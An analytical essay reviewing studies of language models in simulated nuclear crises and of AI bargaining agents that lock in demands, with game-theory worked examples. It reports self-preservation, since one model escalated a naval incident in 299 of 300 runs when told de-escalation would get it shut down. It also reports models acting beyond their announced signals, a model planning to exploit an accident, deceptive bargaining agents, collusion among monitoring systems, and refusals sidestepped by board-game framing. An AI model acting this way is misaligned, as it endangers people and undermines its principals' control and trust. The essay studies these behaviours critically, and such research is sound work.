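In the surveys about Estonia, people decided whether to give way to a machine. Other researchers have put language models, the systems behind chatbots, in charge of both countries in an imaginary crisis. These models can write threats, explain them and pick a move from a list.

This work starts from the wargames in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024). In each game, a single model played eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

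### Payne's tournament

Two years later, another experiment let researchers compare what models announced with what they did. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

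The two countries resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has more and better nuclear weapons, and the other has a much larger army. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action that did not have to match it. Both sides moved at the same time.

The models chose from 30 steps, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each step a number between −95 and 1000, but the models saw only descriptions. The side that took the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game.

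Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model chose a step at or above 125, where nuclear signalling begins, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a step one to three levels higher. Only the country whose choice was replaced learned that it was an accident.

### Why so few opponents backed down

Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, most of which were signals and threats rather than strikes. For actions at or above 450, the level of a limited nuclear strike, Payne gives a de-escalation rate of 18% in the main text but 14% (4 of 28 cases) in an appendix, where one more case would have made it 18%.

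Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred opponents. But he does not report how often opponents de-escalated after conventional moves. If they did so only 10% of the time, a 25% rate after nuclear threats would suggest that the threats had some effect.

No model chose any of the eight conceding steps, even the purely symbolic ones. The most accommodating step they took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, in about 7% of their decisions. Payne calls this alarming, and suggests that training may have made models unable to capitulate or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

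The rules offer a simpler explanation. The side on the lower step lost territory, and the scenarios included warnings that backing down would drive away allies or bring down the government. The scoring gave leaders no credit for lives that a concession might save. A human playing to win would also have had little reason to concede.

The rules also rewarded nuclear use. Until a player had reached step 450, threatening to destroy cities gained no more territory than a much milder nuclear threat. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, but his measure covers everything from 450 upwards, including steps 850 and 950, which are threats against cities rather than strikes. Some of those games may therefore have had no nuclear strike. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) uses the same percentage in its headline for the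 share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals.

### Signals and deadlines

The three models played very differently. The wins in this table leave out the games that models played against themselves:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
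| All-out nuclear war by choice | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All-out nuclear war by accident | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Payne describes Claude as cunning because its actions usually matched its signals at low stakes (84% of the time) but went further than it had announced once the crisis turned nuclear. Part of this contrast probably comes from his measure, which counted an action as a match if it was within 50 points of the signal. Near the bottom of the scale, a model could announce sanctions, order artillery fire and still be counted as matching, while near the top almost any change of step was a mismatch. Still, between 200 and 500 on the scale, Claude went beyond its signal 70% of the time and fell short of it only 3% of the time, and accidents were too rare to explain that difference.

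GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between games. Without a deadline, it was restrained in both its signals and its actions, and it lost every game against another model. The median of its highest steps was 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) without a deadline and 900 with one. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

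Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with. In one scenario, both leaders were told that whoever hesitated faced total annihilation, and in another, that all options must be considered. However, a more controlled experiment supports him. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) describes 320 games with four models. War broke out in 65% of the ordinary games, and in all of the games that the models knew would last exactly ten rounds. Game theory predicts an effect in this direction, since on the last turn nobody has a reputation to protect or retaliation to fear.

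### One deliberate all-out war

All-out nuclear war happened three times, but a model chose it only once, when Gemini did so on the fourth turn of the scenario about annihilation. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning (950) in one and a series of tactical strikes (725) in the other, and the accident rule raised both to all-out war (1000). Payne says this plainly in his main results, but some of his footnotes say that GPT-5.2 "chose" all-out war, and at one point he describes it as willing to go that far.

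A critique on the online forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents could only make an action more aggressive. It also notes that Payne's totals for each model include steps the model did not choose. Both of GPT-5.2's accidents ended the game, so the model had no later turn to explain or retreat.

Accidents belong in a simulation like this because Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" relies on the risk they create. A model that issued the final warning was running a 5% to 15% risk of all-out war. GPT-5.2 is responsible for taking that risk, which is different from choosing the war. If each nuclear-level action has a 10% chance of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident in ten actions is 65%. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games.

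The models handled accidents badly. Accidents occurred in 46 turns. The instructions prompted models to consider telling the other side, but no model clearly said that an escalation had been unintended. Opponents interpreted the accidents as deliberate aggression. Gemini wrote that an accident had made it look more reckless than it was and that it would take advantage of this.

### Did credibility speed up escalation?

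One of Payne's most striking claims is that high credibility on both sides accelerated conflict, because each side believed the other's threats and escalated instead of backing down. The evidence is the three games that models played against themselves:

| Pair | Credibility of both sides | First nuclear-level action | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
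| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini and Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

These games do not support the claim. The two GPT-5.2 leaders were also highly credible, but their game ran to the 40-turn limit and neither went beyond nuclear signalling. The pair with low credibility was the first to take a nuclear-level action. There is only one game per model, and the Claude and GPT-5.2 pairs played different scenarios, so even a clear pattern would have been weak evidence.

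Payne's better point is that it matters what each model was credible about. A reputation for honesty deters opponents only if the player sometimes makes serious threats. Opponents believed that GPT-5.2 would do what it said, but without a deadline it mostly promised restraint, so they learned that they could take advantage of it.

Payne also says that his results support Schelling's ideas about commitment. He counts how often models wrote about commitment, which Claude did in 85% of its games. But the tournament tested announced threats rather than commitments, because no model could bind itself to a signal. A model that ignored its own signal lost only some of its reputation. Opponents also saw each signal only after the turn was over, together with the action, so it could not influence their move in that turn.

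The best test is the 285 conditional threats, in which a model said what it would do if the other side did something. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to carry them out, while Claude made 34 and usually followed through. Yet opponents de-escalated at almost the same rate, after 27% of GPT-5.2's threats and 29% of Claude's. Following through seems to have done little to make Claude's opponents back down immediately, though 34 threats are too few to be sure. A study of commitment would need to let a model lock in its next move and show the opponent that it had done so.

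### Asking one question at a time

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) has far more data and reports much lower rates of nuclear use. The researchers asked eight models to advise a real country in 151 scenarios written by experts. The study is a joint project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models.

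Half of the scenarios (76) are about escalation, and the rest are about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and added sentences that raised the stakes, producing 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

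The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Recommendations to use nuclear weapons stayed below 2% for every model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never made one. Models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. The gap might be a bias, but it might also reflect real differences in how these countries plan to use their weapons.

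Jensen and colleagues' "under 2%" is a share of answers, while Payne's "95%" is a share of games, which explains part of the gap between them. An average game contained about 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of such games would include it at least once. The rules of Payne's game may explain the large difference that remains.

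The benchmark also shows that a single answer is weak evidence of what a model usually recommends. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Payne's 21 games included at most two for any combination of models and scenario, too few to show how much of each result was due to chance.

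GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. In the benchmark, two sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised its rate of choosing nuclear options by only 4.2 percentage points. Alarming language alone therefore probably doesn't explain the change Payne saw in games with a deadline.

The model's objective may matter more. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame about a border dispute between two nuclear powers. When the AI players set their own goals, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson do not claim to know why their results differed from Payne's, because they ran each version only a few times and let the players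 write their own moves instead of choosing from a list.

Newer models than those in the tournament can also be ready to launch when someone tells them to win. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision in the last round of a contest over resources. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, so a launch guaranteed victory without retaliation. The table shows how often four of the models launched, with 30 runs for each figure:

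| Model | Losing: English / Japanese | Level: English / Japanese | Winning anyway: English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

When ordered to win, GPT-5.2 launched almost every time, even when it would have won anyway, although it was the most restrained player in Payne's games without a deadline. Given the same orders in English, Claude Opus 4.6 launched only when it was losing, so both the objective and the choice of model matter. When Claude reasoned in Japanese, it often mentioned moral costs that the prompt had left out. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims.

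### Reducing escalation with prompts and settings

If wording can change a model's choices this much, it should also be possible to make models more cautious. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) tested this in a simplified form of the wargame by Rivera and colleagues, using one small model, Mistral-7B, and running each version ten times. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

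| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Summary of research on escalation added to the prompt | Not stated | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Less randomness in the model's answers | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The last instruction also eliminated nuclear actions, although the ten original runs had included only about six. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Results from one small model are weak evidence for that conclusion, and the countries still escalated over the 14 days, though less than before. The study also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals. In Payne's tournament, a model that reliably chose restraint lost to opponents that identified this pattern, so a government might be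 tempted to remove such an instruction as soon as it seemed to be losing.

A user also can't be sure what a prompt will do. When Touchent added a sentence telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write all its analysis in English, the model's launch rate in the scenario it was already winning rose from 40% to 93%. The added sentence had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, and the prompt was already in English.

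### From role-play to deployed agents

Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked directly whether to launch. The launch rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would recommend a real strike, but they show that a model that refuses to answer can change its response when the same decision is described differently.

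A model's written reasoning is also uncertain evidence of why it acted. Payne uses the roughly 780,000 words of reasoning his models produced to explain their behaviour. In informal tests reported in Fitoussi's *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to decide whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians on its own side, when the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Playing the United States against China, it struck 10 times out of 12. With the countries swapped, it never struck. It gave moral arguments each time and never gave the enemy's nationality as a reason, although only the countries' names had changed. Claude Haiku 5.5 showed a weaker form of this pattern, and Claude Opus 5.5 did not show it.

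Fitoussi also tested whether models would risk a war to stay in operation. All five models he tried normally responded to a minor naval incident with a diplomatic protest. When he added that parliament would shut the AI down if it de-escalated again, Grok escalated in 299 of 300 runs, while the other four almost always still de-escalated. These are a blogger's experiments, but they give a concrete example of what Schelling described, an agent with interests of its own. A principal who delegates threats to such an agent may get escalation that serves the agent's interests rather than the principal's.

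Panda and Reddie argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that games like these provide data about language models, not about human crises. They suspect that models escalate partly because their training text contains many works on threats and resolve, including Schelling's, and much less on how to accept defeat. If so, Payne's models may sound like Schelling because they were trained on his work, and their behaviour is not independent support for his theory.

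Role-play is more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. Someone who had watched only the games without a deadline might have judged GPT-5.2 the safest of the three models. In *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin (2026) accepts wargames as stress tests for AI systems that influence decisions, but not as proof that such a system is safe to use. Jensen and colleagues add that a deployed system needs separate testing because its instructions, documents and tools may make it behave differently from the model alone.

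An AI agent that negotiates contracts would often have a deadline and orders to get the best terms, and models escalated most under these conditions in these games. Its developers could run the finished agent through the same negotiation many times, changing only the deadline or the wording of its goal, and count how often it makes a threat and how often it carries one out.

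## AI agents that lock in demands before bargaining

The models in Payne's tournament could threaten one thing and do another. An AI bargaining agent could instead bind itself before talks begin, so that it cannot accept less than it has demanded. Its principal might want this for the same reason as Schelling's house buyer. If the other side sees that the agent will reject anything under 60% of the total, the other side may settle for the remaining 40%.

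### Five ways to bind an agent

The simplest way to lock in a demand is to write the bargaining rule as a short, fixed program and show it to the other side, which can read and test it. But that program may not control what the agent does. The Effective Altruism Foundation gives the example of two robots that exchange programs and then each press a button. Reading a robot's program doesn't prove that the robot will press the button the program selects. A trusted third party could run both programs and carry out the result. This would also make the commitment harder to undo, because a principal who runs the program on its own computers can replace it at any time before the deal.

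An agent can also put money at stake through a smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain, a ledger maintained by many computers so that no single party can alter it. Suppose the agent puts down a deposit that it forfeits if it accepts less than 60 of 100 units. If failing to reach a deal is worth zero to the agent, the deposit has to be at least 60, because with a smaller one the agent could still gain by accepting an offer just below 60 and losing the deposit. Anyone can check the terms and the amount. It is harder to check that the principal can't get around them, for example by taking the missing units in a separate payment or making the deal through another company. The principal can also choose to lose the deposit. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers could connect agents to commitment devices that people already use, such as escrow payments and legal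 contracts.

A third method is to train a model to carry out its threats and then freeze its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which matches game theory terms with machine learning terms, lists frozen weights as the counterpart of a credible commitment. If the principal allows it, the other side could examine the training records or put the model through practice negotiations. Practice negotiations can mislead, because the model may behave differently in a situation they left out, as GPT-5.2 did when Payne's games had a deadline. The principal can also undo the commitment by retraining the model, changing its instructions or switching to another model.

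An agent could build a successor whose only task is to hold out for the demand, instead of changing itself. DiGiovanni gives the example of subagents bound to instructions that others can audit, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems. Companies do something similar with managers. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay by a researcher at the same centre, describes a manager whose job is to keep the company in a market, whatever the profit, and who will therefore fight a new competitor when the owners might have given way. The other side could watch all of the successor's training, but a successor as complex as the agent that built it is no easier to understand. The original agent can undo the arrangement if it kept an off switch or control of the assets, so the other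 side has to make sure that it kept neither.

The last method is reputation, which the other side checks by looking at the agent's record. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, doubt that AI agents will have stable reputations, because people can start and stop them at will. An agent that has broken its word could return under another name. *Commitment and credibility* adds that a good record in small deals is poor evidence about large ones, since most agents would keep their word while the stakes are low. To undo this kind of commitment, the principal only has to break its word and accept the damage to later deals, which is zero if there are none.

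### How readable programs can support cooperation

Being able to read the other side's program can make a threat believable, but it can also make cooperation possible where it would otherwise fail. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed this in 2004 with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

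Tennenholtz let each player submit a program that reads the other player's program before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they get 3 each. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, which Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, define as a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

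The test for identical code is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one player writes the program in C++ and the other writes it in Python, the two programs will defect against each other. Two alternatives examine what the other program does instead of its text.

One alternative program searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate, and defects if it finds none. Mathematicians have proved that two copies of this program will cooperate with each other if the search allows long enough proofs, even though this seems circular because each cooperates only after proving that the other will.

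*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) analyses the other alternative, a program that simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's choice. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each cooperates without running a simulation in a small share of cases. If that share is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after 20 runs on average.

Real agents will rarely see each other's full code. They may only be able to question the other side's model, or may know only which company made it. Duclaux and colleagues extended the theory to such cases by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of its opponent's code. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation. They warn that AI systems meant to check each other's work could use the same transparency to collude.

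### A bargaining game over 100 units

Suppose two agents have to divide 100 units. Before they talk, each either stays flexible or locks in a demand for 60, without knowing what the other has chosen. Two flexible agents split the units equally. A flexible agent that meets a locked one accepts the remaining 40. If both have locked in 60, their demands are incompatible, and each gets the no-deal payoff, d.

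| | B stays flexible | B locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 40, B gets 60 |
| A locks in 60 | A gets 60, B gets 40 | Each gets d |

When d is below 40, this is the game of chicken again, and agents that choose at the same time cannot settle which of them will yield.

In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent locks in with the same probability p, which has to make the other indifferent between its two options. A flexible agent expects 50(1 − p) + 40p, and a locked agent expects 60(1 − p) + dp. Setting these equal gives

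p = 10/(50 − d).

If d is 0, p is 0.2, so both agents lock in 4% of the time and each expects 48 units. If neither could commit, each would get 50.

The result depends heavily on the size of the demand. If the agents can lock in a demand of x instead of 60, the formula becomes p = (x − 50)/(50 − d).

| Demand (x) | Value of no deal (d) | Each locks in | Both lock in | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
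| 60 | 20 | 33% | 11% | 46.7 |
| 60 | 0 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 60 | −50 | 10% | 1% | 49 |
| 70 | 0 | 40% | 16% | 42 |
| 80 | 0 | 60% | 36% | 32 |

When failed talks would lead to a worse outcome, the agents are more cautious about locking in and end up slightly better off on average. A larger demand has the opposite effect. An agent that locks in can gain more and one that stays flexible is left with less, so both lock in more often. With a demand of 80, each expects less than a third of the units, although they could have split them equally.

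These figures assume that both agents know the payoffs and care only about their own average result, and that a flexible agent always accepts 40. But people often refuse unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game, and an agent could copy them or follow a policy of refusing. If flexible agents turn down 40 more than one time in six, locking in 60 yields less than 50 on average even against a flexible agent, so there is no reason to do it.

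Tennenholtz's idea can solve this game. Suppose both agents submit a program that asks for 50 if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise demands 60 and accepts nothing less. Each gets 50, and an agent that switches to another program gets at most 40. But the demand for 60 is a threat that can be triggered by mistake. If the two programs differ by one harmless comment, both demand 60 and the deal fails, even though neither principal tried to take more than half.

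### When both sides lock in before they can look

If the agents moved one after the other, and the second saw what the first had done, there would be no conflict, because the second would take 40 instead of d. DiGiovanni's agenda describes how conflict can still occur when verification takes time. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, but each needs some time to verify what the other has done. During that time both may lock in 60%, and each then discovers the other's commitment too late to back down.

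The risk of a collision, in which both agents lock in before either can see the other's move, depends on how long verification takes compared with the time between the two decisions. Suppose that each agent locks in at a random moment within the same hour. The chance of a collision is about 3% if verification takes one minute and about 31% if it takes ten. But the first to lock in gets 60 and the second gets 40, so neither has any reason to wait. If both act within the first minute, a one-minute delay guarantees a collision. Faster verification therefore helps little if the agents also become faster at committing themselves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls this a commitment race and warns that in a large network, commitments that a few agents set off could spread and do much more damage.

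One possible fix is to make the commitments conditional. Each agent would demand 60 but withdraw that demand if it verified that the other had made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni doubts that this would be enough, because an agent that expects the other side to exploit its willingness to withdraw might make its demand unconditional instead.

The 100-unit game supports this objection. If both agents make conditional demands, both withdraw them and get 50 each. If only one demand is conditional, the agent that made it withdraws it and gets 40, while the other gets 60. If both demands are unconditional, each agent gets d. These payoffs are the same as before, with a conditional demand taking the place of flexibility. If d is 0, each agent therefore still makes its demand unconditional 20% of the time, and they collide as often as they did without the repair.

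The Effective Altruism Foundation suggests a more modest commitment, in which an agent carries out its threat only if the other side refuses a particular split. Each agent expects 48 from the original game, so both would gain from any split in the narrow range that gives each side between 48 and 52. An equal split is in the middle of that range, but in a real negotiation the two sides may disagree about what counts as equal, which would make these commitments incompatible too.

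### Does AI make binding easier?

Unlike a government or a chief executive, a software agent can apply a complicated condition without getting tired or embarrassed, and its principal can copy it exactly and show its code to others. The agent can also act without waiting for anyone's approval. *Multi-Agent Risks* notes that a commitment may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which gives principals a reason to hand over more decisions. It also warns about rigid and mistaken commitments. Its example from outside AI is the restaurant chain Red Lobster, whose endless shrimp deal some have blamed for its bankruptcy.

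Today's AI agents are hard to inspect because they run on neural networks with billions of weights, not on short programs that anyone can read. *Commitment and credibility* points out that scientists still largely cannot explain the behaviour of a worm with only 302 neurons, although they have mapped the connections between them. A much more powerful system could act as an arbitrator and check the agents' intentions, but running it might cost more than the deals are worth.

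Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested the easier task of reading ordinary code. They gave language models 239 programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. It did almost as well (84%) after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it was apparently following the logic. Newer models would probably score higher. But an error rate of about one in eight is high for a commitment that depends on a correct reading, and the people who wrote these programs were not trying to fool the reader.

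In a second experiment, models wrote programs to play against each other and could inspect the opponent's earlier code. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told a model to deceive where that would help, it sometimes wrote code that seemed meant mainly to mislead, but it gained little advantage. After the first round, the programs relied less on reading each other's code and more on how the opponent had behaved.

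An agent's announcements are even weaker evidence than its code. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some models invented claims about their alternatives to a deal. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found strategic deception by agents in simulated bargaining, and warns that training agents to make as much money as possible could produce it in real use. An agent may also promise in good faith something it cannot do. *Empty Commitments* (2026) uses its title as a term for promises of later action that an agent's setup cannot carry out. For example, a chatbot might promise to check back tomorrow even though nothing will restart it.

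However, a threat can work without good verification. Suppose an agent says it has locked in a demand for 60 of 100, and the other side thinks this is true with probability c. If the other side insists on an equal split, it gets 50 when the claim is a bluff and 0 when it is true, or 50(1 − c) on average. When c is above 20%, this is less than the 40 it would get by yielding. A doubtful commitment may therefore be enough to make the other side yield when it would lose a lot from a failed deal. But if doubtful claims succeed, more agents will bluff, and the other side will have good reason to believe them less.

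*Commitment and credibility* predicts that AI systems will find it easier to make cooperative commitments than threats, because parties that both want a deal will allow inspections, while the target of a threat does not want to help verify it. The essay makes an exception for simple mechanisms, which suit destructive threats because outsiders can understand them quickly. This seems right, and it suggests that early AI threats are more likely to rely on a deposit or a few lines of fixed code than on a carefully trained model. Simple mechanisms are also the least able to detect when circumstances have changed.

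### What experiments have found so far

Few experiments test this directly. None of the studies described here let two agents lock in demands and learn too late that the other had done the same. Several treat a threat as a type of message. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) labels threatening language in negotiations, such as a warning that an agent will take everything and ruin the deal for both sides. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) counts a message as a threat if the agent says it will worsen the other's position unless the other gives way. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues used 101 scenarios in which an agent, always the target of the threat, gives in or refuses.

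*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) describes the experiment that comes closest to a binding ultimatum. Copies of one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, represented three groups, each instructed to get the most for its own group. One copy made a single final offer, which any of the three could veto. In one game, a veto would leave the proposer's group with 41 points and the other two with 42 each. The second group's representative requested a plan that would have given the proposer's group 51 points, the second group 58 and the third 60. The proposer instead offered a plan that gave its own group 77, the second 33 and the third 71, and the second group's representative vetoed it. The proposer's group ended up with 41 points, although another available plan would have given it 57 and left the other groups better off too.

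Only 6 of 60 games ended in an agreement that benefited everyone, although a proposer choosing plans at random would have offered one in half of the games. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. The voters were predictable. They approved every offer that helped all three groups, and the representative who stood to lose vetoed every other offer. The proposers were given the payoffs and reminded that they needed three votes, but they usually still asked for too much. One-sided commitment can therefore fail as badly as two-sided commitment if the agent that commits does not work out what the others will accept.

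There is more evidence on commitments that both sides agree to. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, had six models play four games in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved on average:

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
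|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners each round, with their own and earlier partners' records | 23% |
| New partners each round, with only their own records | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that can choose moves for the players | 70% |
| A contract with automatic payments | 80% |

Reputation did poorly, and more information about past partners made it do slightly worse. Binding contracts did best, but they benefited some models more than others. On a scale where 0% is the result if everyone defects and 100% is the result if everyone cooperates, one version of Gemini 3 Flash reached 114% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 56%. Tewolde and colleagues found that Claude was sometimes too generous. A commitment that both sides accept can therefore still leave one principal with a bad deal.

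Wyse and colleagues let agents write their own contracts. Two players cross a board of red and blue squares, and each has chips of only one colour, so they often need each other's help. In one version, a player can promise chips for the other's later moves and then break the promise. In others, the players first negotiate a contract that either a program or another model enforces. Across six models, such contracts could bring more cooperation than ordinary trading. Under one type of contract, a player that has run out of the promised chips immediately scores zero, whether it planned to cheat or miscounted.

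Threats of punishment may also affect AI agents differently from people. In experiments, people usually contribute more to a common fund when they can punish each other. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that allowing punishment lowered final contributions in four of nine models. In the Ultimatum Game, only one of twelve models matched the average human offer of 40%. A principal who bases an agent's threats on what works on people could therefore misjudge an AI opponent.

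Without special instructions, most models do not seem prone to lock in high demands. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. In bargaining games against each other, models typically demanded between 32% and 51% of the total, so most of their demands were compatible. In games of risk such as chicken, 20 of the 25 rarely took the dangerous option. But Affonso did not test different goals on a large scale, and Ali's proposers, instructed to get the most for their group, usually demanded too much.

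Affonso's results also show that an agent's record may be a poor guide to its behavior after an update. In cooperation games, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50% of the time, while its later counterpart, GPT-5 Mini, did so 6% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than half the time in the ninth of ten rounds but never in the tenth.

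## Surrogate goals and other ways to make failed bargaining less costly

Some researchers accept that AI agents will sometimes lock in incompatible demands, and try to reduce the resulting damage, including from any threats the agents then carry out. This is difficult because an agent that would lose less from a failed deal may demand more.

### Burning money instead of buying negative ads

Oesterheld and colleagues explain surrogate goals with an example in which an AI agent makes business decisions for Bob. A competitor, Alice, tells the agent that she will spend $100 on negative ads about Bob unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his agent to care about Alice burning $100 of her own money exactly as much as it would care about her spending $100 on the ads. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent refuses and she goes ahead, she loses $100, as she would have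 by buying the ads, but Bob is unharmed.

To see who gains, suppose the market is worth $400 to either Alice or Bob, and the ads would cost Bob $1,000 in lost trade. The agent gives in 70% of the time, and Alice always carries out her threat when the agent refuses.

| | Alice threatens to buy ads | Alice threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's expected loss | $580 | $280 |
| Alice's expected gain | $250 | $250 |

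A surrogate goal removes the harm from threats that Alice carries out, but it does not protect Bob from extortion, since he still loses the market 70% of the time. Alice is no worse off, whereas she would lose her $250 if Bob committed his agent to refuse every threat. But she also has no reason to switch from buying ads to burning money. DiGiovanni therefore suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal, so that burning $99, for example, works as well as buying $100 worth of ads.

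Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

### Aliceland and Bobbesia

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, considered principals who trust their representatives' skill but cannot predict what they will do. By default, each principal tells its representative to play the game as well as possible. A new set of instructions is a safe Pareto improvement if every principal is certain to do at least as well as under the default. In symbols, the condition is

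u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty,

where Γ is the original game, Γˢ is the game that the representatives play under the new instructions, Π is the outcome they reach, and u is what that outcome is really worth to the principals. Nobody has to estimate how likely any outcome is.

In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. A country with an army can invade one without an army, so going unarmed is never a good choice. If both countries are armed and demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

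The parliaments can instead tell both commissions to leave the armies at home, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The numbers in the table are the payoffs to Aliceland and Bobbesia, in that order:

| Who demands the desert | Default, with armies | New game, as the commissions must value it | New game, real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −5, −5 | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
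| Aliceland only | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Bobbesia only | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

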